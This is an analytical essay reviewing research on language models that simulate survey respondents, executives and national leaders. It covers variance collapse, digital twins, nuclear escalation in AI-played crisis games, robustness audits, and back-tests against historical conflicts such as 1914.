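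Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models hedge on a subject as sensitive as sovereignty. Their test gives this mixed support. When they removed the safety training, Gemma's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0 to 18.5 per cent, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2 to 18.6 per cent. Whatever the cause, the models did worst on sovereignty, which would matter far more than welfare to planners simulating Taiwanese politics in a crisis.

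### Too alike and too typical

Simulated people often differ from one another less than real people do, which researchers call variance collapse. Some of it would occur with any method of prediction. Suppose that what a model knows about people explains a quarter of the variation in their answers. If it gives its best guess for each person, the guesses will vary only half as much as the real answers:

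standard deviation of guesses / standard deviation of real answers = √0.25 = 0.5

The rest of the variation comes from information the model doesn't have, so a best guess leaves it out. In the Taiwanese study, the random forest's answers had 72 per cent of the real spread. Two of the language models had more (84 and 85 per cent) and one had less (67 per cent). Ku and colleagues reasonably conclude that variance collapse is partly a property of the task, not only a defect of language models.

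Researchers can restore the spread of answers by adding randomness, but this doesn't make the answers about any individual more accurate. In one of Wang's checks, 95 per cent of the model's variation within countries came from random differences between runs, and the simulated answers still had only about 60 per cent of the real spread. A realistic amount of disagreement in a simulated population is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured who disagrees with whom.

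The problem persists in newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the answers of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to questions about immigration and ethics, 30 times each. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated people differed too little from one another, and the links between their opinions bore little resemblance to the real ones.

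Models can also stereotype by exaggerating differences between groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men like pop music, but a model estimates 90 and 20 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall average is 55 per cent in both cases, so a check on averages would miss the error. Ma and colleagues found that three models simulating the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans exaggerated the differences between men and women and between racial groups, and linked taste to class in outdated ways. A simulated leader could similarly act like a typical autocrat or general and lack the traits that distinguish the real leader.

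### Simulations of one known person

Instead of a few characteristics, researchers can give a model a detailed record of one person. They call the result a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, put the same questions to the twins, and compared each twin with its human counterpart. They scored accuracy as

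accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

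The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but random answers score 63 per cent. Giving the model a person's 500 answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins capture differences between people, but a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only 4 per cent of the variation. The twins' averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking just ten real people.

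An earlier project got a much better result. It simulated more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85 per cent accuracy on a general survey of American attitudes. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time and the simulations match them 68 per cent of the time, the relative accuracy is 85 per cent. The adjustment is sensible because a simulation can't be expected to match people's answers more reliably than they do themselves. Peng and colleagues object that the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much they had already covered the subjects of the test questions.

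The two projects also calculated correlation differently. The interview project correlated each person's real and simulated answers across questions. A model can do well at this just by knowing that almost everyone values their family more than their local council. Peng and colleagues correlated the real and simulated answers to each question across people, which gives no credit for knowing what people in general think. This stricter method is better for testing a simulated leader, because most governments will protest when a neighbour seizes their ships, so predicting a protest shows little knowledge of the leader.

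The form of the information also affects accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) simulated 500 participants in a long-running German survey and tested the simulations on 183 questions that the models had not seen. When given all the available information about a person, models predicted answers more accurately from a list of past answers than from a written summary. A persona prompt for a leader is normally a written summary, so prompt writers could test whether a plain record of past decisions works better.

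### Company executives

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) tests something closer to simulating leaders. Since 2002, Duke University has asked chief financial officers of American companies in a quarterly survey to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the executive behind each of 6,075 answers from public companies. The prompt gave the executive's name and company, the date, facts about the firm, and any answers the executive had given in the previous three years. The model could search the web but was told to ignore anything published after the survey date.

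This design largely avoids training-data leakage, because the survey has never published individual executives' answers. The model could still have used its knowledge of what later happened to the economy. To check for this, Graham and colleagues looked at the survey from early 2020, just before the pandemic caused a global slump. The simulated executives were no gloomier than before, as expected if the model had followed its instructions.

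How well the model did depended mainly on whether it had seen the executive's past answers:

| Past answers in the prompt | Variation in real answers explained | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 17 |
| One to three | 33% | 14 |
| More than three | 49% | 13 |

The last column comes from the formula

typical error = 17.6 × √(1 − share of variation explained)

where 17.6 is the standard deviation of all the real answers. It assumes that the spread is the same in each group and that one first rescales the model's scores to fit the real ones. Without any past answers, then, the model would reduce the error by only about one point compared with giving every executive the average score.

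Graham and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt for the same set of executives. The company profile and web search together explained about 10 per cent of the variation. Past answers alone explained 31 per cent, and the full prompt explained 38 per cent. Past answers also prevented most of the variance collapse. In a typical quarter, the simulated scores had 90 per cent of the real spread for executives with past answers and 26 per cent for those without.

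The model's score helped predict an executive's new answer even after the researchers accounted for the previous one, so the model was not just repeating the last answer. Its scores also tracked, to some extent, when a particular executive was more optimistic than usual. This is the most relevant result for simulating a leader, because an analyst wants to know how one person will react to events, not how that person differs from others. But the model overstated these changes. After adjusting for the general mood of the quarter, a 10-point rise in a simulated executive's score corresponded to a rise of about 3 points in the real executive's.

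Repeated runs gave almost identical scores, with only about 4 per cent of the variation coming from differences between runs, yet the model had little information about executives without a history. An opponent that makes the same decision in 95 of 100 runs may therefore be just as wrong about the leader as one whose decisions vary more.

*Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) simulated chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies from their interviews, press coverage and annual reports. Software scored each executive's texts on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then built several versions of 25 executives and gave each version a standard questionnaire on the same concerns. They did not have the executives' own answers.

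The version given only the scores tended to reproduce them, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 on every concern except authority. Adding the texts weakened the match, for example from 0.64 to 0.35 on fairness. The version given only the texts showed little consistent agreement with the scores. The scores-only result mainly shows that the model can follow a numerical description, much as Hogan and Brennen's hawks followed theirs. The texts-only result is more worrying, because many simulated leaders are based on the same kind of public text. It is also ambiguous, since the software's scores may be a poor measure of an executive's morals.

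Garzon-Vico and colleagues then simulated 181 executives and asked the simulations whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. They compared the answers with those of 307 participants in an earlier study, not with those of the executives. Concern about harm influenced the simulated executives' judgements less than the real participants'. The researchers read this as a realistic "CEO flavor", because executives may reason more coldly than other people. They may be right, but only the executives' own answers could show that the simulation is wrong, because the researchers' comparison counts similarities to ordinary people as success and differences from them as realism.

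### From executives to heads of government

Far more is on record about a president than about a finance chief, including speeches, interviews, biographies, former colleagues' memoirs and, for a long-serving leader, many decisions. A language model has probably read much of it. If the results for executives carry over to leaders, past decisions should be the most useful part of this record. But they will probably be less useful for predicting a president's next decision, because a president rarely faces the same choice twice, while an executive answers the same question every quarter.

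A model that simulates a thousand voters can be wrong about nearly all of them and still predict the election result, because the errors partly cancel. This can't happen when it simulates a single leader. Running the simulation repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but any mistaken idea of the leader is the same in every run. The spread of decisions across runs therefore doesn't measure how uncertain analysts should be about what the leader will do.

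Leaders also make public statements to influence others, whereas the executives answered a confidential survey and had little reason to mislead anyone. A president who threatens to close a strait may have no intention of doing it and may want only to frighten shipping insurers and extract a concession. A model trained on many speeches and news reports that repeat the threat may carry it out when playing that president.

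Finally, a leader's decision, unlike a survey answer, depends on what an opponent does. A model could reproduce a president's opinions on trade, alliances and the use of force perfectly and still misjudge when she would back down in a blockade. Simulations of legislators are easier to check because votes are public, which makes legislators attractive subjects for work such as *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025).

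Researchers could narrow the gap by simulating people who have held high office and can still answer questions. They might build simulations of twenty former ministers from public records, then ask the ministers in private what they would do in several invented crises. Each crisis should continue for several moves, so that the ministers have to respond to an opponent. Repeating some of the questions a month later would show how consistent each minister's answers are.

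The researchers should then compare each simulation's answers with those of all twenty ministers. If the simulation of a former defence minister matches her answers no better than it matches those of the other nineteen, it has captured only how ministers in general behave. Comparing the simulations with a simple baseline, such as always choosing the ministers' most common answer, would show whether capturing that general behaviour required a language model. Former ministers who agree to take part may be more candid and more predictable than sitting leaders, so a good result would probably overstate how well the method works on the leaders analysts most want to understand.

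## Does the opponent's behaviour come from the actor, the model or the game?

Analysts can test an AI-played opponent even when they can't interview former ministers and have no record of the leader's choices. They change something in the simulation, rerun it many times, and check whether the opponent's behaviour changes. A valid opponent should respond to changes in the situation that the real actor would care about. It should behave the same when only the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the underlying language model changes, because the real actor never encounters these.

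A simulated president whose port is under blockade should probably choose differently if the analysts cut her fuel reserve, but not if they reformat her biography as a bulleted list. If the list makes her more warlike, part of the forecast comes from how the biography is formatted.

### The same crisis with different models

Most of the evidence comes from studies of escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight nations dealing with one another over 14 simulated days. Each nation was named after a colour and had goals and a history loosely based on a real country's. Every day it chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical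 interest.

In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, most of the models escalated even without a prior incident. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some of the nations had conflicting goals from the start, but escalation without an incident suggests that the model or the game caused part of it. A single model played all eight nations in each simulation, so any aggressive habit it had would appear in every country. The researchers warned that details of their prompts probably affected the results.

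In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. State Alpha has a cautious, intellectual president and the larger nuclear arsenal. State Beta has an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk and the larger army. Every turn, each leader picked one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

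Payne's results depended heavily on which models were playing. Three pairings faced the same test of an alliance's credibility, apparently once each:

| Models playing | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Nuclear threat against major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Nuclear strike on a homeland military base | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Announcement that nuclear use was under consideration | 40 |

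Each model played both leaders during the tournament, and Payne reports that its style persisted whichever one it played. He offers this as evidence that the Cold War flavour of the two roles did not dictate the results. The same finding counts against using the models as stand-ins, because a cautious intellectual and a cunning gambler should play differently even when the same model plays both. The evidence from 21 games is only suggestive, but it points to the model as a stronger influence than the persona.

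Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Real leaders may also take more risks when time is running out, so a response to deadlines is not a fault in itself. But nobody knows how large the response should be, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different crises. In one of these crises, the briefing for both leaders included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that uses nuclear weapons in that crisis may be responding to the sentence as much as to the deadline.

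### What the rules and the menu contribute

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Any player that worked out these rules and wanted to win had a reason to escalate, whichever leader it was playing.

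The game could also escalate without either player deciding to. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved the action up one to three steps. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, the model had chosen a lesser action and an accident escalated it. Payne's totals include both wars.

The figure of 95 per cent needs a baseline too. Four of the 30 options involve a nuclear strike. Suppose that both sides never surrender completely and otherwise pick at random for ten turns. The probability of at least one strike is

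1 − (25/29)^20 ≈ 0.95

so random play would produce the same headline number. The models were clearly not playing at random, since they never made a concession. But the share of games with at least one strike rises with the number of turns and the number of nuclear options on the menu, which makes it a poor measure of how readily a model uses nuclear weapons. The share of moves that are strikes, set beside a random player's share, would be more informative.

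### Training text or objectives?

The models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers like Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and voice their doubts in private meetings that never become training text. Panda and Reddie, who oppose replacing human wargame players with AI, offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it.

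In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives instead. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

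League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot decide between the explanations. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no stated goals in the first two versions, and they could describe any move instead of picking from a menu. Either difference might explain the restraint. Human players showed a similar contrast in RAND's two Cold War games, where they used nuclear weapons only under the mathematicians' fixed rules.

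Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. League and Dawson's players had presumably learned from the same strategic literature in all three versions, yet they went to nuclear war in only one. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a strike, even though Payne's menu and rules were the same for every model. Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless, may also have given GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that deadlines could overcome. That could help explain why models trained on much the same text behave so differently.

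If objectives do matter most, analysts still have to specify the right ones. A model should behave differently when its goal changes, because the goal is part of the description of the actor. But the designer usually has to guess what the real government wants, and an instruction such as "Settle the dispute on your own terms" does not specify how much risk that government would accept to get its way. A forecast of nuclear war may then depend mostly on one sentence that an analyst wrote in the prompt.

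### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors, so that researchers can measure the effect of each one and see whether they reinforce each other. The two studies cover three of the four combinations of goals and moves, though with different crises and models:

| | No stated goal | Goal of winning the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson: players avoid war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
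| Menu of moves | Neither study | Payne, approximately: nuclear use in 95% of games |

Researchers could run one crisis in all four versions with four different models, which makes 16 combinations. With 50 games of each, they would have 800 games, 400 with a stated goal and 400 without. That would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in the rate of nuclear use. They could then calculate

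interaction = (effect of the goal with a menu) − (effect of the goal with free-form moves)

If the goal raises nuclear use by 60 points with a menu and by 10 points without one, the interaction is 50 points, and the menu greatly strengthens the goal's effect. The experiment could reliably detect an interaction of about 20 points.

Researchers have to classify free-form moves before counting them, and whoever classifies them should not know which version each move came from. The menu options should appear in a different order each turn, so that a preference for the first or last option is not mistaken for a preference for force.

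Testing the effect of training text is harder, because researchers can't remove text from a model that has already been trained. Comparing four models doesn't isolate the effect either, since they also differ in their post-training. Researchers could instead further train three copies of a model whose weights are public: one on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, one on the theory of coercion, and one on the same amount of unrelated text. If Panda and Reddie are right, the first copy should escalate less than the third, and the second should escalate more. Finding no difference would be weak evidence against them, because a little further training may not undo what the model learned from a vast amount of earlier text.

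### How the Greenland study infers preferences

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* reports a much larger set of games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Each round, every player chooses one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer, a show of military force or an appeal to an international body.

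Many of the 3,604 games did not involve a language model, so the total is misleading. The researchers' own check classed 1,160 of the 3,615 files in their archive as output from a placeholder program. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real, so the study cannot show how the language of a prompt affects behaviour. The main results use only the English games, but 317 of those 2,572 (12 per cent) are also placeholder output.

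The researchers wanted to know what each model appeared to value as well as what it did. They gave every action a score for its effects and assumed that a player's utility, or overall satisfaction with an action, is

utility = α · own gain + β · κ · other's gain − γ · |own gain − other's gain| − δ · norm violation − η · broken promise

The Greek letters are the weights to be found, except for κ, which is 1 if the other side's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was neutral. So α measures self-interest, β the tendency to repay good or bad treatment, γ dislike of unequal outcomes, δ respect for norms, and η the reluctance to break promises. The model is more likely to choose actions with a higher utility:

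P(action) = e^(utility of that action) / Σ e^(utility of each possible action)

A computer then searches for the weights that make the model's recorded choices most likely.

Suppose a show of force would gain the United States 0.5 and violate a norm, while an appeal to an international body would gain it 0.2 and violate nothing. Leaving out the other terms, a player with α = 2 and δ = 1 gets a utility of 0 from force and 0.4 from the appeal, and chooses force 40 per cent of the time. With δ = 0, it would choose force 65 per cent of the time. A lower rate of force can therefore indicate greater respect for norms, but the rate alone is not enough to determine the weights, because α = 0 and δ = 0.4 also produce a rate of 40 per cent. To separate the weights, the researchers need choices among several actions with different mixtures of gains and violations.

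The researchers tested the method on 100 invented players whose weights they already knew. The average error for each weight was between 56 and 106 per cent of that weight's range, so they rely on the signs of the weights and the order of the models, not on exact sizes. The test was harsh because each invented player made only 40 choices, while each real model made about 9,000 or more. But the signs are not fully reliable either, since 5 of the 40 weights changed sign when the researchers dropped games in which a technical failure had replaced a model's move.

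The weights for norms fit how much the models escalated, largely because the researchers calculated them from the same choices. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest weight and escalated least, while Kimi K2.6 has a negative weight, as if it were attracted to violations, and escalated most. The researchers' theory also predicted that a strong dislike of inequality would favour cooperation, but Kimi has the strongest dislike even though it escalated most. The researchers rightly add that a weight describes a model with a particular prompt, not the state named in that prompt.

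### Framing, legal language and model origin

The wording of the scenario had a large effect in the English games:

| Emphasis of the prompt | Moves that escalated |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.7% |
| The United States may really acquire Greenland | 28.6% |
| International law and Greenland's right to self-determination | 10.9% |

All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. On an index that combines escalation, broken promises and norm violations, Kimi's score rose from 0.065 to 0.248, while Claude's rose only from 0.061 to 0.077. Some response is reasonable, because a government has reason to act differently when its territory is seriously threatened. No humans played the same game, so it is impossible to say whether Kimi or Claude responded more realistically.

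Legal language is a clearer test of the effect of wording, because Greenland's right to self-determination exists whether or not a prompt mentions it. The researchers conclude that such language strongly reduces escalation. But they used the legal and threatening prompts in separate games, so the legal prompt may have left the models near their neutral rate. A fourth, "mixed" prompt, which presumably combines the two, is a better test. If the games divided evenly between the study's two versions of Russia, the published totals imply that about 25 per cent of moves under the mixed prompt were escalatory, which would mean the legal language offset only a small part of the threatening prompt's effect.

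The researchers also found that the three Chinese models differed from the five Western ones. They report a probability of about 10^−259 that chance alone would produce such a difference, but their calculation treats 77,137 moves as independent when they come from only eight models. Under the threatening prompt, the Chinese models ranked first, second and fourth on the index. Three models drawn at random from the eight would rank at least that high about 4 per cent of the time (2 of 56 possible combinations). This result is suggestive, but three companies' models are too few to support a conclusion about Chinese models in general.

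In another result, only three models playing the United States ever won concessions over Greenland without coercion, and they did so in 58 games altogether. The researchers infer that the choice of model could determine whether an adviser sees a peaceful option at all. The problem here is more serious, because 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese and so may not have been played by a language model.

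### When models differ more than countries

In the English games, the share of moves that escalated ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude to 31.7 per cent for Kimi. The two models played the same set of roles, though not in equal numbers. If both are meant to represent the same governments, at least one model's rate must differ from the true rate by about 12 percentage points or more.

A small difference between two simulated countries could be correct, since countries like Denmark and Canada might really behave alike in a crisis. But if changing the model regularly alters simulated Denmark's behaviour more than replacing Denmark with Russia does, the simulation mainly provides information about language models. An agency that switched model suppliers could then receive a new assessment of Russia without any new intelligence about it.

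The Greenland study allows this comparison for one kind of behaviour, breaking an earlier commitment:

| Role | Average of the eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 20.4% | 11.0% and 36.5% |
| Denmark | 8.6% | 2.3% and 15.0% |
| United States | 5.2% | 1.1% and 11.9% |
| NATO | 4.3% | 1.0% and 9.7% |
| Russia | 3.9% | 2.3% and 6.6% |
| Canada | 2.9% | 0.0% and 7.5% |

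The models' averages across the six roles range only from 4.5 to 9.1 per cent. The role explains about 67 per cent of the variation among the 48 combinations of model and role, and the model explains about 4 per cent. The other 29 per cent comes from chance and from how particular models play particular roles. Greenland accounts for much of this pattern. Without it, the role explains 30 per cent, the model 15 per cent and the remainder 55 per cent.

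On this measure the role matters more than the model, as a valid simulation requires, but the roles may still be wrong. The simulated Greenland breaks its word far more often than any other player, and the simulated Russia does so less often than every other player except Canada, which few specialists on Russia would expect. The figures also include the placeholder games and depend on a program that searches the text for contradictions, so the program may have picked up something about how the models write when they play Greenland.

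### Auditing for robustness

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, propose that researchers systematically test which changes to a simulation alter its result. They distinguish changes to the design, such as who can talk to whom, from changes to the representation, such as rewriting a prose persona as a table. Researchers often neglect changes to the representation because they assume two texts with the same meaning will have the same effect.

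The format of a persona prompt can change an AI player's behaviour even when the actor it describes stays the same. Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The persona always described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. Changing it from plain prose to a descriptive bulleted list reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. Across the persona formats, the largest gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had little effect, so an audit has to find out which details matter in each case.

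These were not wargames, and a player in a crisis has much more information to act on than a one-line persona, so the effect may not be the same size in a wargame. But persona prompts are the usual way to create an AI-played opponent, and the people who write them rarely have a reason to choose prose over a list.

The audit has five steps. Researchers state their claim, separate the possible changes that matter to the real subject from those that don't, and decide in advance what result would show that the claim holds up. They then report what happened and limit the claim accordingly. A claim that holds up is "robust", one that holds only under certain real conditions is "scope-limited", and one that depends on irrelevant details is "implementation-sensitive". If there is too little evidence, the verdict is "inconclusive".

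For the blockaded president, the claim might be that a fuel shortage makes her more likely to send an escort. Her alliances and her coalition partner could reasonably affect that decision, but the format of her biography, the order of her options and the choice of model should not. The analysts might decide beforehand to accept the claim if low fuel raises the escort rate by at least 10 points in every version. If the effect disappears when she has a strong ally, the claim is scope-limited. If it disappears when her biography becomes a list, they should not report it as a finding about her.

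Ye and colleagues agree with critics that every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices, and reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason. Critics may also argue that language models are not people, so even a stable result is no evidence about human behaviour. Ye and colleagues accept that such a result is weaker than evidence from human subjects, but think it deserves more weight than an unstable one. This modest claim is probably right, but a stable result can still be inaccurate. A simulated president who sends the same diplomatic note in every crisis would pass any test of whether rewording the prompt changes the response, and several models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

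The last objection is cost. Three formats, two menu orders, three models and two levels of fuel make 36 versions of the president's decision, or 1,800 runs at 50 runs each. That is affordable for a single decision but soon becomes expensive in a long game with several players. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the audit to how the results will be used. An analyst who only wants ideas about what the president might do needs little more than a few different prompts and models, while one advising a government on how to respond to her needs all 36 versions.

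## Can an AI-played opponent be tested against history?

A back-test starts a simulation at some point in the past and compares the simulated decisions with what happened. Unlike a robustness audit, it can detect an opponent that behaves consistently but wrongly. Forecasting researchers tried the method on human players long before language models existed, and their results set a standard for AI-played opponents.

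### Students who acted out real conflicts

Around 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators in a series of trading simulations. The results looked so wrong that the executives ignored them. The company suffered for this, and a manager later told the researcher Kesten Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". The simulation apparently had predictive validity despite lacking face validity.

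*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports a systematic test with six real conflicts: a protest by artists over government support, a distribution deal proposed by the Philco Corporation, a pay dispute in American football, an investment decision at British Steel, a drug company's conflict with the users of its product Panalba, and a nurses' strike.

Everyone in the test read a description of a conflict and picked the outcome from the same list of three to six possible decisions. The unaided judges, who had no special knowledge of the conflicts, chose the decision they thought most likely. Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same but could apply their expertise. The role-players, mostly students, each adopted one role before reading about the dispute, then met the other parties and negotiated until they reached a decision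 or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The nurses' dispute, for example, had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
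| Steel investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Panalba | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

On average, the unaided judges did no better than random guessing. On the first two conflicts they did much worse, so they must have shared a mistaken idea of how such disputes end. Most role-playing groups reached the real decision in every conflict except the artists' protest.

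*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting* (Green, 2004) kept five of the original six conflicts and added three of types that game theorists prefer, because critics could object that Green had picked conflicts that did not suit game theory. Across these eight, the role-players were right 62 per cent of the time, the game theorists 31 per cent and the unaided students 32 per cent.

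### How far to trust the human benchmark

The experiments are a weak test of game theory itself. Green wrote to 558 people, and only 21 sent back usable forecasts for the first study. Student raters gave their explanations an average of only 2.2 out of 10 for how far they applied game theory. Neither problem affects the comparison between role-players and unaided judges.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended Green's paper against reviewers' criticisms. He pointed out that the Panalba role-players all played members of the same company board, so they did not act out a conflict between opposing parties. Without that case, role-players were right 61 per cent of the time and game theorists 28 per cent. He also treated each conflict as a single observation and calculated that two equally accurate methods would differ this much about 3 per cent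 of the time. That is more sensible than counting every forecast separately, since 83 of the 158 role-play forecasts were about Panalba. But Armstrong was not an independent referee, because he and his colleagues had collected the earlier data for four of the six conflicts, and he had promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers.

The reason role-playing worked is not entirely clear. Extra information probably does not explain it, because Armstrong and a colleague had found earlier that giving unaided judges the role descriptions did not make them more accurate. Effort is harder to rule out, because a role-playing group had about six members who worked for up to an hour, while a judge typically worked alone for half an hour or less. A fairer comparison would include groups of six who discuss the conflict without taking roles.

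If interaction is the reason, analysts should have language models play every party and negotiate, instead of asking one model what an adversary will do. The 62 per cent figure is a useful target, though most of the conflicts were about pay or business, and none was a war.

However, researchers cannot simply give the same conflicts to a modern language model, because it may have read Green's descriptions, which he put online, and his papers, which discuss the outcomes. Green relied largely on obscurity to keep participants from knowing the outcomes. He disguised British Steel as "Zenith" without changing the substance, and used real names in the first version of the nurses' dispute. This worked well enough with people. One of the 170 Zenith role-players recognised the case but did not remember the decision, and Green excluded the answer of a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest.

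### Replaying 1914

*War and Peace (WarAgent)*, by Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), is the best-known attempt to back-test language models on wars. It simulates the two world wars and China's Warring States period. Its models are now obsolete, but the study is still a good guide to what can go wrong.

A language model played each country, using a written profile of the country's leadership, military strength, resources, history, main policy and public mood. Britain's profile, for example, listed 530,000 soldiers and the world's strongest navy. The First World War simulation began with the assassination of the Austro-Hungarian heir. In each round, the countries could send messages, mobilise, declare war, or make and break treaties. A second model checked every move for formatting and logical errors, such as accepting an alliance that nobody had offered.

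Hua and colleagues ran the simulation seven times with each model and scored the sixth round in three ways. For alliances, they divided the countries into blocs and measured how much a country's simulated bloc reveals about its historical one. For mobilisations and declarations of war, they used the Jaccard index:

score = (items in both the simulation and the record) / (items in either)

If history has five declarations of war and the simulation produces six, four of them correct, the score is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The results for the First World War were:

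| | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude 2 | 60.7 | 16.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 7.8 | 78.1 |
| Rule: every country mobilises | – | – | 87.5 |

The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the scoring. Every one of the eight countries except the United States had mobilised by early August 1914, so a rule that everyone mobilises scores 7/8, only slightly less than GPT-4. In the Warring States simulation, the same rule scores 100 because all seven states count as mobilised.

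Another experiment in the paper makes the mobilisation score look even less meaningful. When Hua and colleagues replaced the assassination with the sentence "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened," all eight countries still mobilised by the fifth round in all three runs, though none declared war. Hua and colleagues read this as a sign that a major war was inevitable. A simpler explanation is that models in a war game tend to mobilise.

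The outbreak of war is not a much better test, because a world war began in every standard run with every model, including runs in which GPT-3.5 had Britain fighting France and Serbia fighting the United States.

The answer key also mistakenly omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914, though it is meant to cover events up to that date. GPT-4's Britain declared war on Germany in one of the seven runs and lost points for it.

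Changing the country profiles gives some evidence of how the models reach decisions. Cutting Germany's army and navy to about a third, or tripling France's, had no clear effect on when or whether they went to war, though a real German government with a third of its army would probably have been more hesitant to fight Russia. Deleting the history of Franco-German hostility stopped the two countries from fighting each other directly, and describing the American public as more confident made the United States seek alliances in the first round. Hua and colleagues conclude that history and policy matter more than military strength. With so few runs, the results could equally mean that the models respond to descriptions of motives and overlook numbers.

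### Did the models remember the war?

Hua and colleagues disguised the countries because a model might reproduce memorized history instead of simulating it. Britain became Country B, France Country F and Germany Country G. The lost provinces of Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines", and the murdered archduke became the king of Country A. But the letters are the countries' initials, and the published list of changes leaves the United States under its own name. A reader who knows some history could probably identify the war from an assassination in Country A, a hostile Country S and an island with the largest navy in the world.

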